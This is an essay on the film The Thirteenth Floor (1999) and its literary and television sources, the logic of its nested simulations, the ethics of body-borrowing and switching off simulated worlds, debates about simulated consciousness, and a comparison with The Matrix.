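# The Thirteenth Floor (1999) and simulated people who do not know they are simulated

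## The film, its sources and the rules of its three worlds

*The Thirteenth Floor* is a 1999 science fiction thriller. Josef Rusnak directed it and wrote the script with Ravel Centeno-Rodriguez, and Roland Emmerich was one of its producers. In the story, a Los Angeles computer company has built a simulation of the city as it was in 1937. The people inside it think they are real. So do the people who built it, until a murder investigation leads one of them to discover that the Los Angeles of 1999 is also a simulation, and that people in 2024 are running it. The 1937 city is therefore a nested simulation, one that simulated people have built. The world of 2024 appears to be base reality, the unsimulated world whose computer runs the others, though the last shot casts some doubt on that.

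In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes pure sims from biosims. A pure sim is a simulated person whose body and brain exist only in the simulation. A biosim is a biological being outside the simulation who is connected to it, taking in its sights and sounds and sending movements back. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, is a biosim, because his real body lies in a pod. Nearly everyone in *The Thirteenth Floor*, including the hero, is a pure sim.

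### From opinion polls to time travel

The story comes from Daniel F. Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), also published as *Counterfeit World*, a satire on polling set in 2034. Pollsters known as Certified Reaction Monitors stop citizens to ask about every conceivable subject, and the law obliges the citizens to answer. About a quarter of all jobs have something to do with polling, according to Switchel Philosopher's *Simulacron-3*, a blogger's rereading of the book. As a remedy, an engineer named Hannon Fuller creates an electronic city of 10,000 people whose reactions a client can study without questioning anyone. The city is the third attempt, which gives the novel its title. Yoke (2019) recounts in *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye* that Horace Siskin, the businessman behind the project, wants the simulator reprogrammed to project him as the ideal presidential candidate.

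Fuller dies mysteriously, and Doug Hall takes over his work. Hall gradually realises that his own world is also a simulator, and that people in a world above built it for the same purpose and put the pollsters there to question its inhabitants. A simulator that replaced the pollsters would deprive those people of their data, so they kill Fuller, make the pollsters riot and finally prepare to switch off Hall's world.

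Simulating the public was already a business when Galouye wrote. The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in 1959, tried to predict by computer how a campaign's messages would move different groups of voters. Some people credited it with a significant effect on the 1960 US presidential election, a claim that Chalmers thinks may be overblown. The historian Jill Lepore (2020), in *If Then*, treats the company as a forerunner of Facebook and Cambridge Analytica. Chalmers describes the company and the novel in the same chapter but doesn't say that Simulmatics was the model for Fuller's city. A better-attested source is Frederik Pohl's short story "The Tunnel Under the World" (1955), which also concerns a world constructed for market research. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Galouye, Daniel F* calls the novel "in a sense" a reworking of that story.

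Rainer Werner Fassbinder turned the novel into *World on a Wire* (*Welt am Draht*), a two-part serial that West German television broadcast in October 1973. He shot it on 16 mm film in forty-four days and, according to Criterion's *World on a Wire*, relied on mirrors, glass and video monitors instead of special effects. Hall becomes Fred Stiller and Fuller becomes Professor Vollmer. The simulator's owner and purpose also change. It belongs to an institute for cybernetics and futurology which, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Welt Am Draht*, uses it to create a possible future and explore new technologies. More than 9,000 "identity units" live inside it, and the staff can delete any that misbehave.

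The serial keeps the novel's ending. In both, the hero's lover comes from the world above. She once loved the man the hero is modelled on, but running a simulation has turned that man into a sadist in the novel and driven him mad with power in the serial. When the hero is about to die, she swaps the two men's minds, so that the operator dies in the simulated body and the hero wakes up in the operator's. At the end of Galouye's novel, the lover, Jinx, admits that she will miss the dead man's flair for inventing exotic names, such as Pacific and Mediterranean.

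Emmerich had grown up with the serial. In 1994, when he was receiving scripts about virtual reality, he thought the serial was better than all of them and helped secure the remake rights, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Thirteenth Floor, The*. Michael Ballhaus, Fassbinder's cinematographer on the serial, became executive producer, and Rusnak had 32 days to shoot. The machine's purpose changed again in Rusnak's film, where it is close to a video game in which the user travels to an earlier period and plays out fantasies. Rusnak told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, that he chose the 1930s because American audiences remember them fondly. The interviewer, Charles Mudede, disagreed, citing the crash and the Dust Bowl. He thought the original market-research plot would have made the film somewhat less like *The Matrix*, which had opened two months earlier.

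Mudede may have been right about the marketing, but the new purpose is important to the story. Fassbinder's Stiller borrows a simulated person's body to inspect the simulation. In *The Thirteenth Floor*, the product itself offers the chance to borrow somebody's body, and all the crimes in the plot result from this.

### The plot

Most of the leading actors play two or three people with the same face.

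| Actor | 1937 | 1999 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craig Bierko | John Ferguson, bank clerk | Douglas Hall, Fuller's protégé | David, Jane's husband |
| Armin Mueller-Stahl | Grierson, antique dealer | Hannon Fuller, inventor | Jane's father |
| Vincent D'Onofrio | Jerry Ashton, bartender | Jason Whitney, programmer | none |
| Gretchen Mol | none | Natasha Molinaro, grocery clerk | Jane Fuller |
| Dennis Haysbert | none | Larry McBain, detective | none |

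The film opens in 1937. An elderly man writes a letter in a hotel room, leaves it with the bartender Ashton for a friend named Douglas Hall, goes home and lies down beside his wife. He wakes in a computer laboratory in 1999. He is Hannon Fuller, who invented the simulation of 1937 that he has just left, and the laboratory is on the thirteenth floor, a number that many buildings leave out. Soon afterwards somebody stabs him to death in the street, and in the simulation Ashton has opened the letter.

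Hall inherits the company and becomes the main suspect. He cannot remember the night of the murder, and the evidence is strong enough to make him doubt his own innocence. A woman named Jane Fuller appears, says she is Fuller's daughter, whom Hall had never heard of, and wants to shut the simulation down. A second bartender, in 1999, tries to blackmail Hall and is found dead. Jane gives Hall an alibi. To look for Fuller's message, Hall has the programmer Whitney send him into 1937, where he occupies the body of the bank clerk Ferguson. Ashton at first denies having any letter from Fuller. On a later visit he admits he read it and, enraged by what he has learned about his world, nearly drowns Hall before Whitney can pull Hall out.

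McBain, the detective, then establishes that Fuller never had a daughter. Hall finds Jane's double working in a grocery store, and she does not know him. He follows the letter's suggestion, drives out of the city and reaches the place where his world ends. Jane comes back and explains that his world is one of thousands of simulations, and the only one whose inhabitants have built a simulation of their own. She entered Hall's world after Fuller's death to take over the company and close the 1937 world. She has fallen in love with Hall, who is a copy of her husband David. David has been using Hall's body to act out violent fantasies and committed both murders with it.

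Out of curiosity, Whitney enters the 1937 simulation in Ashton's body and dies there in a road accident. Ashton wakes up in the laboratory in Whitney's body. Hall shows him the machines that run his world and tells him that the laboratory's world is a simulation too. David then takes over Hall again, kills Ashton and goes after Jane, but she has warned McBain, who shoots him. Hall wakes in 2024 in David's body and meets Jane and her father, the man on whom Hannon Fuller was modeled.

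### How a mind moves between worlds

Call the person who comes down from the world above a visitor, and the simulated person whose body the visitor takes over a resident. This Is Barry, a blog that explains film plots, pieces together most of the procedure from what happens on screen:

1. The machine loads the visitor's mind into the resident's body. Every visitor in the film uses a lookalike.
2. The visitor takes control and the resident's mind gives way. As the critic M. Keith Booker (2019), in *The Thirteenth Floor*, notes, visitors keep their own memories and know that they are in a simulation.
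3. A timer, or a colleague at the controls, brings the visitor back. Whitney warns that more than 60 minutes inside could be dangerous.
4. The resident comes to, often in a strange place, with a gap in memory.
5. If the body dies while the visitor is in it, the visitor dies, and the resident wakes up in the visitor's body one world up.

Residents keep some memory of what a visitor does in their body. Grierson, whose body Fuller has been using to sleep with young women, half remembers the encounters as dreams. He could smell the women's perfume when he woke, and his wife suspects an affair. When Hall first meets Jane, he feels that he already knows her. RetroZap, a pop-culture site, attributes this to earlier meetings between Jane and David while David was in Hall's body.

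The fifth step matters most to the story, and the deaths in the film are the way to check it. The rule doesn't cover Fuller's death, after which nobody wakes up in another world, because he had already come back from 1937 when David stabbed him. He died in his own body, in his own world, with no visitor in him. The old man in 2024 is Jane's father, a different person who was alive all along. Fuller's murder does illustrate the fourth step, because David committed it in Hall's body and left Hall with a bloody shirt and no idea how it got that way.

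Whitney's death fits the rule. He is visiting Ashton's body when the car kills him, and Ashton, the resident, moves up into Whitney's body. David's death follows the same pattern one level higher. McBain shoots David while he is visiting Hall's body, and Hall moves up into David's. Ashton's death a little earlier works like Fuller's. He is living in Whitney's body with no visitor in him, so when David kills him he dies, and Whitney does not come back. The rule also explains why the struggle in 1937 was so dangerous. If Ashton had drowned Hall, the bank clerk Ferguson would presumably have woken up in the laboratory.

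Every death in the film is consistent with the rule, but only two really test it, and no character ever states it. Hall and Ashton don't know how Ashton got out. It is also unclear why, when two minds share a body that dies, the mind that belonged there survives. This Is Barry suggests that death destroys whichever mind is active and releases the passive one. That fits the pattern, but it doesn't explain why the passive mind should travel upwards, or why the visitor cannot return to a body lying unharmed in the laboratory. Galouye and Fassbinder avoid this problem because in their versions a woman at the controls makes the switch on purpose.

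It is equally unclear where the resident's mind goes during the visit. RetroZap raises the question about Ferguson but offers only a comparison with the television series *Quantum Leap*, in which the displaced people sit in a waiting room. Grierson's perfume might mean that the resident is dimly present throughout, or only that his brain keeps storing impressions while someone else uses it.

The film treats the last transfer like Ashton's, even though Ashton moves from one simulated brain to another and Hall, if 2024 is what it seems, moves from a simulated brain into a living one. Visitors are also not quite biosims in Chalmers's sense. Neo's own brain does his thinking while he is connected, but David's mind seems to leave his brain, since Hall ends up in it. And Hall has no biological brain when he visits 1937.

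### The edge of the world and the last shot

In his letter, Fuller proposes an experiment in which you drive somewhere you would never normally go and do not stop for any sign or barrier. Ashton tries it first and discovers that 1937 is a simulation. Hall tries it later, in a scene Chalmers describes in Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, an extract from his book. Hall heads for Nevada and drives past signs reading "Road closed" until the mountains turn into thin green lines. The simulators had built only Southern California, and beyond it is a wireframe, the line outline from which computer graphics start. A reader's letter in Locus Online points out that the episode comes from the novel.

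Chalmers calls this kind of simulation local. It takes much less computing power than simulating a whole universe, but an unsimulated region cannot interact properly with the simulated one next to it, and he remarks that a blank beyond the mountains makes a simulation unconvincing. Millions of people live in the Los Angeles of 1999, and some of them must want to travel outside it, to Las Vegas for example. The film also doesn't explain how Fuller came to suspect the truth. Booker notes the omission, and This Is Barry guesses that Fuller once drove too far himself.

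According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the film originally had an ambivalent ending, which the filmmakers reshot after test screenings so that Hall wakes happily in a sunny future beside the sea. Rusnak described the new ending as a deliberate choice. He told The Stranger that everyone wants "an ending with a gorgeous woman looking at you", and that he did not care about the flying machines in the background.

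Some of the ambivalence survived. Jane is just starting to tell Hall about the world he has woken up in when the picture shrinks to a thin line of light and goes black, like an old television being switched off. Booker takes this as a hint that 2024 is also a simulation, with another world above it, and RetroZap and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction read it in much the same way. The evidence is slight, since it consists of a single visual effect that none of the characters sees. Booker also observes that every film is a simulated world in which an audience loses itself for a while, and on that reading the screen that goes dark may simply be the one in the cinema.

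## How the film treats the moral status of simulated people

*The Thirteenth Floor* opens with the words "I think, therefore I am", credited to Descartes. The critic Jonathan Rosenbaum found this pompous in a film whose characters "barely think, much less exist" (*Reality Bites*, Chicago Reader, 1999), but the quotation has some bearing on the plot. Descartes wanted something he could be sure of even if his senses misled him about everything else, and he found it in his own thinking. Hall and Ashton can still use his argument to establish that they exist, although they turn out to be wrong about almost everything else. But the argument only proves a thinker's existence to that thinker, so Fuller, who built Ashton, cannot use it to find out whether Ashton is conscious.

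The epigraph can't prove that simulated people are real, so the script has Hall assert it. After Ashton nearly drowns him, Hall tells Whitney that the people of 1937 are "as real as you and me". In *The Slipstream of Mixed Reality*, a scholarly reading of the film, N. Katherine Hayles and Gessler point out that this is truer than Hall knows, since he and Whitney are simulated too.

Ashton has already made the same claim more violently. He shoots Hall in the leg, demands to know whether that is real, and asks how Hall likes "having your life fucked with". He resents both being artificial and having strangers interfere with his world, but he shouts about the interference. According to This Is Barry, Ashton had noticed Hall and Ferguson changing places in the same body.

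McBain reacts more calmly to learning that he is simulated. After shooting David, he asks Jane whether somebody is going to unplug him, then asks her to go home and "just leave us all the hell alone down here". Because he speaks for everyone in his world and doesn't want a way out of it, his request is the closest thing in the film to a claim of rights.

Hayles and Gessler conclude that the film recognises the rights of simulated people. Their main evidence is David's attack on Jane. If he killed her in 1999, she would also die in 2024, so they argue that what people do in a simulation has real consequences and cannot be a game. But Jane is a visitor from outside the simulation. It could kill her as any faulty machine might, which doesn't show that Natasha, the simulated woman whose body she is using, matters too. Evidence for that has to come from what the characters do to simulated people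 and who gets the blame.

### Creating people and not telling them

Neither Fuller's company nor the people of 2024 told their creations that they were simulated. The film barely treats this as a wrong, and Fuller even defends it at the start, when he says "Ignorance is bliss" and adds that for once he agrees. Filmotomy's *Questioning Reality* takes this line as the film's advice. Yet Fuller goes to great trouble to tell Hall. He doesn't try to tell Grierson, and he never meant Ashton to read his letter to Hall. Fuller evidently thinks a friend is entitled to know what he is, but doesn't apply this to the people he created.

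It isn't obvious that simulated people are harmed by not knowing they are simulated. In the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, Chalmers says that discovering we were simulated might be shocking, but that life would go back to normal after a while. *Précis of Reality+* summarises his argument that a simulated life can be good. He argues that life in a virtual world as rich as ours is about as valuable as life on a planet that engineers have made habitable, which is about as valuable as ordinary life. Life in the virtual world is therefore about as valuable as ordinary life, even though somebody designed that world.

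McBain fits this prediction fairly well, but Ashton doesn't fit it at all. However, Chalmers is mostly thinking of perfect simulations, whereas Ashton's world has an edge he can drive to and visitors who take over his neighbours.

A better complaint against the makers is about what they put into the simulation. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) argues that if our world is simulated, everything bad in it would appear to reflect its makers' cruelty or callous disregard. Fuller could have built any city he liked, but out of nostalgia he built one in the Depression. In the first scene, he leaves a wad of money for a young prostitute asleep in his hotel room. Unlike an ordinary visitor to 1937, he had put her poverty there himself, or at least left it in.

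### Taking over a resident's body

Visitors never ask residents for permission to use their bodies, because asking would mean telling them they are simulated. Grierson is left with the shame of what Fuller has done in his body. In the letter he writes at the hotel, Fuller reports that his own world is simulated too. He must know by then that someone from the world above could use his body in the same way, yet he has spent the evening using Grierson's. The women he is with are also victims, since they cannot know who he is.

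David uses Hall's body for murder and leaves Hall to face the police. Jane uses Natasha Molinaro's body for her whole imposture, and also to have dinner with Hall and start a love affair with him. The last time she uses it, David tries to rape and kill her. Natasha herself serves mainly as a clue in the plot. After Jane leaves for good, Natasha presumably comes to her senses near the scene of a fatal shooting, with no idea how she got there.

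Hall also takes over Ferguson's body. After the fight at the pool, Ashton ties Ferguson up and puts him in the trunk of a car.

David, Fuller and Jane all take over simulated people's bodies, but the film punishes only David. Jane says that he "made himself a god, and it corrupted him", and he dies. Fuller remains the father figure whose murder Hall wants to solve, and Jane gets the man she loves. Neither of them commits murder in a borrowed body, which justifies treating David's killings differently, but the film also holds him to a different standard for taking the body at all. Hayles and Gessler draw the lesson that it is always wrong to sacrifice someone else "to gratify sadistic desires". The word "sadistic" exempts Fuller, who is lustful, and Jane, who is in love. Yet Grierson and Natasha still lose control of their bodies, and if they are as real as their visitors, a kinder motive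 doesn't supply their consent. Jane could argue that she had to warn Hall about her husband, but that might excuse only one visit, and not the dinner.

### Switching a world off

Jane comes to 1999 to close down the 1937 simulation, and Hall wants to do the same after Ashton attacks him. Hall insists that the people of 1937 are real, but also that the company must shut their world down. If they are real, shutting it down would be what Hayles and Gessler call "mass murder". They think the film wasted an opportunity here, because the same threat drives the later part of Galouye's novel.

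Hall could have stopped the visits by locking the laboratory, without killing anyone in the simulation. Perhaps he only wants to end the visits, as a government might close an abusive children's home, but the children survive when a home closes.

When McBain asks about being unplugged, Jane tells him no. Yet she had intended to unplug Ashton, Grierson and Ferguson, who differ from McBain only in living one level further down. This is the film's clearest inconsistency. The 1937 simulation may also be shut down before the film ends. In an exchange quoted on the website Movie Mistakes, Ashton, by now in Whitney's body, asks "What'd you do to the world?" and Hall replies "Turned it off." Hall may only mean a display. If he means the simulation, everyone Ashton knew is gone, and the story moves on to David's next attack.

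Turning a simulation off doesn't have to destroy it. If the computer saves its exact state, someone can restart it later and the people inside will notice nothing. Whether turning it off amounts to killing them then depends on whether the saved state survives and whether anyone ever uses it. Nothing in the film suggests that Jane planned to restart the simulation.

### Did the film end with a murder?

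Anders Sandberg's post *Re: Movie: Thirteenth Floor* (November 1999), sent to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, described a discussion he and some friends had after watching the film. He admired the film's consistency. He also asked, "Did the movie end with a murder, and was it a crime?" but did not answer the question.

McBain has the best defence. He shoots a man to stop him from killing a woman, and most legal systems allow that. But the body belongs to Hall, who has done nothing wrong, and McBain apparently knows this because Jane telephoned him beforehand. He has no reason to expect that Hall will survive. He is like a policeman whose target is holding a hostage, except that he cannot shoot the target without hitting the hostage.

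Jane is harder to excuse. This Is Barry reports that she knew when David would next enter Hall and was glad afterwards that her plan had worked. It also says that users of the simulation don't know that a resident can move up a level when a visitor dies. Jane can hardly have planned Hall's escape without knowing this. If she did know, she waited for David to attack and had a policeman kill him so that Hall, whom she preferred as a husband, would take over his body. If she didn't, she was prepared to let Hall die, and he survived by luck.

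Jane also seems to have had another option. David's body was in 2024, connected to a machine, so somebody could presumably have pulled him out of 1999, as Whitney had pulled the drowning Hall out of 1937. Her case for self-defence is therefore weaker than the film makes it look, though none of this proves that she is a murderer, since David had just killed for the third time and may have been impossible to stop for long.

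The authorities would struggle to treat David's death as a crime. In 1999, the body is Hall's, and a detective shot it during an attempted murder. In 2024, David's body is alive and well. The film doesn't establish whether the law in 2024 protects simulated people. If it does, David was a triple murderer and Jane could have reported him. If it doesn't, nobody has legally died, and the man who wakes up beside the sea is legally her husband.

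Hall is innocent, since he did nothing to bring about the exchange and has no one to give the body back to. The same is true of Ashton in Whitney's body, yet the film treats Ashton's arrival as an invasion and Hall's as a rescue. Although Ashton has shot one man and kidnapped another, he had better reason than Hall to be angry. David kills him a few hours after he reaches the world above.

### Whether simulated people could be conscious

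These judgements all assume that simulated people are conscious, meaning that they have experiences and do not just behave as if they did. Within the story this is hard to doubt. Jane thinks and falls in love while her mind is running in Natasha's simulated brain, so that brain can evidently support experience, and it would be odd if it did so only for minds from outside the simulation. A screenwriter can stipulate this, but whether a real computer could support experience depends on substrate neutrality, the view that a mind can run on any material if the right processes occur in it.

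Chalmers defends the view in *Reality+* by imagining a computer that simulates every cell in his own brain and all their interactions. To support it, he imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, while the person goes on talking and acting as before. If experience required living cells, it would have to fade during the process, even as the person sincerely described bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that the experience remains, because the pattern of activity remains.

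Chalmers then argues that consciousness is what gives a being moral status. He asks people to imagine a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five "zombies", who resemble humans but have no inner life. Most would save the human. Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, holds that only the capacity to suffer or enjoy things counts, but Chalmers disagrees. He imagines a "Vulcan" who thinks and perceives but feels neither pleasure nor pain, and says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. So if simulated humans are conscious as we are, they matter as much as we do, and it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary person. Readers who find that absurd can imagine being one of the five while the simulators in the world above choose.

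In *Sentience and Moral Status*, a forthcoming chapter, he is a little more cautious. He is still attracted to the claims that any kind of consciousness gives a being some moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status, but he grants that neither is obvious. Ashton would have moral status on either view, provided he is conscious at all.

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that a simulated person could be conscious. He first questions Chalmers's description of the simulated brain as "perfect". Timing matters in brains, and no artificial part will match a neuron's timing exactly, so replacing neurons will change what the brain does, at first by a millisecond here and there and eventually by a lot. Experience may then change too. He also suspects that experience depends both on the spikes that pass between neurons and on the brain's large,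 slow electrical oscillations. A computer could store numbers that describe those oscillations without producing them, and he thinks experience needs the oscillations themselves or a physical copy of them.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a simulation need only be as precise as the brain's noise allows, since any neuron might easily have fired slightly later than it did. He adds that a running computer contains real dynamics, with parts that affect one another in real patterns of oscillation. He says the two men disagree about how abstract a pattern can be and still produce consciousness. He favours his own side but accepts that the biological view is a serious possibility.

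Chalmers can answer the worry about milliseconds, because a brain that cannot control its timing very finely cannot depend on very fine timing. He has no comparable proof that an abstract copy of an oscillation will do what an electrical one does.

In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) replies that he never said simulated people had to be perfect copies. He was criticizing Chalmers's argument for substrate neutrality, which relied on perfect copies. He gives a 10 per cent probability that conscious, roughly humanlike simulated people are possible.

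Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, raise a similar doubt for a different reason. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because the mercury physically expands, whereas a digital model of one only represents the expansion with numbers. They cite evidence that brains, too, work partly through continuously varying physical quantities. They combine this with panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is a basic property of matter, and with panqualityism, the view that qualities such as redness are basic. If either view is right, a digital simulation may only describe the ingredients of experience, and the people in it may have no experience or an incoherent one. Summers and Arvan don't commit themselves to either view, and they think nobody can yet say how likely these possibilities are. Incoherent experience would not resolve Fuller's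 moral concern, since a being with confused experiences might still suffer.

### Acting without knowing

Suppose the people of 1937 might or might not be conscious. Chalmers discusses this kind of uncertainty in *Sentience and Moral Status*. He is inclined to think that zombies, which behave like people but lack consciousness, don't matter morally. But he would not kill a planet of them to save a chicken, because he might be wrong, and the loss would then be enormous.

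Switching off the 1937 simulation is the clearest case for such caution. If Fuller's city had 10,000 inhabitants, like Galouye's, and there were a 10 per cent chance that they were conscious, switching it off would carry a 10 per cent risk of killing 10,000 people. Jane would need a very good reason to take that risk, particularly if she could save the program and pause it instead.

Taking over simulated people's bodies for pleasure would also still be wrong. Fuller does it for an evening's entertainment and David does it to indulge his cruelty, and neither purpose justifies a one-in-ten chance of doing such things to a real person. Hall enters the 1937 simulation to look for evidence about a murder, which is easier to defend, though he could have taken more care of Ferguson.

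It is less clear whether Fuller was wrong to create the simulated people. Chalmers urges extreme caution about building AI systems that might be conscious, and by that standard Fuller was reckless. But if the people he created are conscious and have good lives, he also benefited them. Keeping the truth from them is the least serious of these wrongs and the easiest to correct.

Doubt about whether simulated people are conscious has the opposite effect on the case of the shooting. If 2024 is base reality, David and Jane are certainly conscious, but Hall may not be. McBain's defence is then stronger, because the woman he is protecting can certainly die and the bystander he endangers may not be conscious. Jane's position is worse if she planned the exchange, because she gave up a man who was certainly a person for one who only might have been.

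## How the film differs from The Matrix

*The Matrix*, which Lana and Lilly Wachowski wrote and directed, opened in the United States on 31 March 1999, and *The Thirteenth Floor* followed on 28 May. Their heroes, Neo and Hall, both work with computers and believe the year is 1999. Neo learns that it is closer to 2199, and Hall learns that it is 2024. But Hall, unlike Neo, is himself simulated, and most of the other differences between the films come from that.

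### Who is simulated, and who runs the simulation

Neo is a biosim, so he has a body outside the simulation. After he swallows a red pill from Morpheus, he wakes up in that body, in a pod. His muscles have wasted away, and his eyes hurt because he has never used them. Hall is a pure sim with no body of his own outside the simulation, and he gets to 2024 only because David leaves a body vacant.

The Matrix does contain some pure sims, so Chalmers calls it a mixed simulation. His examples in the Nautilus extract are the Oracle, who advises the rebels, and Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation. Smith resembles Ashton in some ways. He knows what he is, hates the world he is stuck in, and, while holding Morpheus captive, says he must get out. The Wachowskis make him the villain. Rusnak's audience has to decide whether a program can feel anything, because Hall is one, while the Wachowskis'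 audience can pity the human captives without deciding, because the captives have ordinary brains.

The simulations also have different purposes. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript *The Matrix (1999)*, machines have defeated humanity in a war and now grow people for their body heat and electricity. The Matrix keeps these people docile. Smith says that the machines first tried a perfect world, but human minds rejected it and "entire crops were lost". The machines replaced it with a simulation of the late twentieth century, including its misery. Fuller also simulated a hard decade, but he chose it out of nostalgia.

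Hall's neighbours are much better off than Neo's, because no one farms them or keeps them in pods. But the machines in The Matrix need their captives alive, whereas the people of 2024 could lose interest in Hall's world and switch it off without losing anything. They run thousands of simulations, and David, the only regular user the audience hears about, is there for fun.

### What the characters can do with the truth

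Neo's discovery makes him powerful. Morpheus teaches him that the rules of the Matrix are those of a computer system, and that some of them can be bent. Neo learns kung fu from a program and eventually defeats Smith. He can also join the free humans who survive in an underground city called Zion. The Matrix ends with Neo promising the machines that he will show everyone else what the machines have been hiding.

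Hall makes much the same discovery as Neo but gains no powers from it. Bloody Disgusting's *Looking Back on the Horrors of Simulation in 'The Thirteenth Floor'* (2024) argues that in most of the better-known simulation films the hero takes control of his surroundings, while Rusnak dwells on how helpless it feels to learn that everything you know is a lie. McBain can only ask Jane to leave his world alone. Hall moves up a level, but his way out could never free a population, since each escape requires a visitor to die while using the escapee's body. In *The Matrix*, the rebels can unplug people one after another, although Morpheus avoids unplugging adults because their minds have trouble letting go.

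Cypher, one of the rebels in *The Matrix*, has lived both inside and outside the simulation and chooses to go back. Tired of bad food and of taking orders, he betrays Morpheus in return for a new life in the Matrix as somebody rich, with no memory of having left. He says "Ignorance is bliss" over a steak he knows is simulated, and Fuller says the same words at the start of *The Thirteenth Floor*. The people in Fuller's simulated 1937 cannot make Cypher's choice, because they have only one life and do not know that it is simulated.

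A.A. Dowd argues in Digital Trends' *25 years ago, The Matrix led a mini movement of sci-fi simulation thrillers* that a digital illusion traps humanity in *The Matrix*, while in *The Thirteenth Floor* humanity is the illusion and has nothing to wake up from. This is a little too strong, because Hall does wake up somewhere. Dowd's word "mirage" also assumes that simulated people are less than real, which Hall denies. But Dowd is right that waking up can't be the general remedy.

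Neo also has less reason to trust his new world than he supposes. Chalmers points out that, for all Neo knows, his old life was unsimulated and the red pill put him in a simulation. In 1999, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek guessed that a sequel would reveal the ruined world outside the Matrix to be the product of another matrix. Willis quotes this prediction in *Hey! What Did You Do to the World?* and adds that the sequels didn't quite fulfill it. *The Thirteenth Floor* had already put one simulation inside another, and its last shot hints at a third.

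### Taking over bodies

According to RetroZap, the biggest difference between the films is that Hall enters 1937 by taking over somebody who already lives there. This is true of the films' heroes. Neo appears in the Matrix as what Morpheus calls a "residual self image", a projection of how he pictures himself, and doesn't take over anyone.

*The Matrix* also has characters who take over other people's bodies. Its Agents can move into anyone still connected to the Matrix, and they do so throughout the film. On a rooftop, an Agent takes over a helicopter pilot. Trinity, Neo's ally, shoots the Agent in the head, and the pilot's body falls.

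In *The Thirteenth Floor*, when McBain shoots David in Hall's body, David dies and Hall survives one world up. *The Matrix* reverses this outcome when Trinity shoots an Agent in a pilot's body. The Agent survives and the pilot dies because, as Morpheus says, "the body cannot live without the mind". An Agent can therefore lose one body after another at no risk to itself. The Agents are also programs that take over biological humans, whereas David and Fuller are visitors who take over simulated people.

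In *The Matrix*, only the enemy takes over other people's bodies, but in *The Thirteenth Floor* the hero, Douglas Hall, takes over the body of Ferguson, a simulated man, before discovering that David has been doing the same to him.

### Bystanders

Morpheus tells Neo that the business people, teachers and carpenters around them are the minds the rebels want to save, but that until they are freed they belong to the system, "and that makes them our enemy". He says many of them depend on the system so completely that they would fight for it, and any of them could turn into an Agent at any moment.

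The second reason is serious, since the rebels can't tell whom an Agent will take over next. It might excuse shooting the pilot once an Agent has taken him over. It doesn't make him an enemy beforehand, and it does little to justify killing the lobby guards, whom Neo and Trinity shoot on their way to rescue Morpheus. The guards are apparently still themselves when they die. If they are connected humans, like most people in the Matrix, they also die in their pods. In that case, doubts about whether a computer can be conscious don't excuse killing them, because they have human brains.

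Ashton reasons somewhat like Morpheus when he shuts Ferguson in a car trunk. Ferguson has done nothing, but he might become Hall again. Rusnak presents this as the act of a man breaking down, while the Wachowskis give the same suspicion to a wise teacher. Ashton's precaution is milder than Morpheus's, since Ferguson is still alive when the trunk closes.

*The Matrix* also has a simulated person, whom nobody worries about. Mouse, one of the rebels, has written a training program that includes a woman in a red dress. He tells Neo that she doesn't talk very much and offers to arrange a private meeting, and another rebel calls him a "digital pimp". She may be no more than a moving picture, in which case the offer harms no one, but the rebels never ask whether she is. Mouse's offer is uncomfortably close to what Fuller does in his hotel room in 1937.

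### Is there a spoon?

In the Oracle's waiting room, a boy bends a spoon by looking at it and tells Neo that "there is no spoon". The rebels often talk about the Matrix this way. Trinity says it isn't real. When Mouse reminisces about a breakfast cereal, a colleague tells him that technically he never ate any. Neo passes a restaurant where he used to like the noodles and says that none of his memories happened.

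Chalmers disagrees, saying in Futures Podcast's *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers* that the objects in virtual worlds are "perfectly real" digital objects, made of processes running on a computer. On this view, there is a spoon and Neo did eat the noodles, and both the spoon and the noodles are digital.

Part of the dispute is about the word "real". Prospect's *Where simulation ends and reality begins* lists five things that Chalmers thinks it can mean:

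1. The thing exists.
2. It has causal powers, so it can make a difference to other things.
3. It is independent of our minds.
4. It is not an illusion.
5. It is a genuine instance of what we take it to be.

He argues that a virtual world that nobody could tell from ordinary life would pass at least four of these tests. The digital spoon exists as data in the machine, and it can stir digital soup. The boy's trick doesn't show that the spoon depends on the mind, because he needs something to bend, and most people in the Matrix can't bend it at all. The fifth test is harder because somebody who grew up with metal spoons could say that a digital one isn't a genuine spoon, although Neo had used only digital ones until the rebels took him out of the Matrix.

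The philosopher Marc Champagne (2024) rejects the whole approach in *The Virtual isn't Real*, objecting that Chalmers makes his case by imagining perfect and permanent simulations, which engineers may never be able to build. Neither film's simulation meets that standard. A black cat walks past Neo twice when the machines change something, and Hall's world stops at the mountains. These faults make a simulation easier to detect, but it is less clear that they make the things in it unreal, since a spoon in the middle of Hall's Los Angeles works just as well after he has seen the wireframe.

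Neo can have real noodles in the Matrix and still be a prisoner, and Chalmers doesn't conclude that Neo might as well have stayed. When Epoché Magazine (2022) asked him about this, he declined to say that life inside and outside the Matrix are "exactly on par".

When Hall calls the people of 1937 real, he treats them as conscious, which goes further than anything Chalmers says about spoons. One could accept that a digital spoon is real and still doubt that anybody in the simulated 1937 feels anything. *The Matrix* avoids this problem for its captives because they are human. In the Nautilus extract, Chalmers turns to Matrix-style simulations when he wants to set the question of consciousness aside.

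### Release and reception

By late May 1999, critics had seen several films about simulated reality. Rosenbaum counted *The Thirteenth Floor* as his fourth virtual-reality thriller in four weeks, after *The Matrix*, David Cronenberg's *eXistenZ* and the Spanish film *Open Your Eyes*. In the Austin Chronicle, Marc Savlov (1999) wrote that filmgoers' sense of reality had been taking "a real pummeling".

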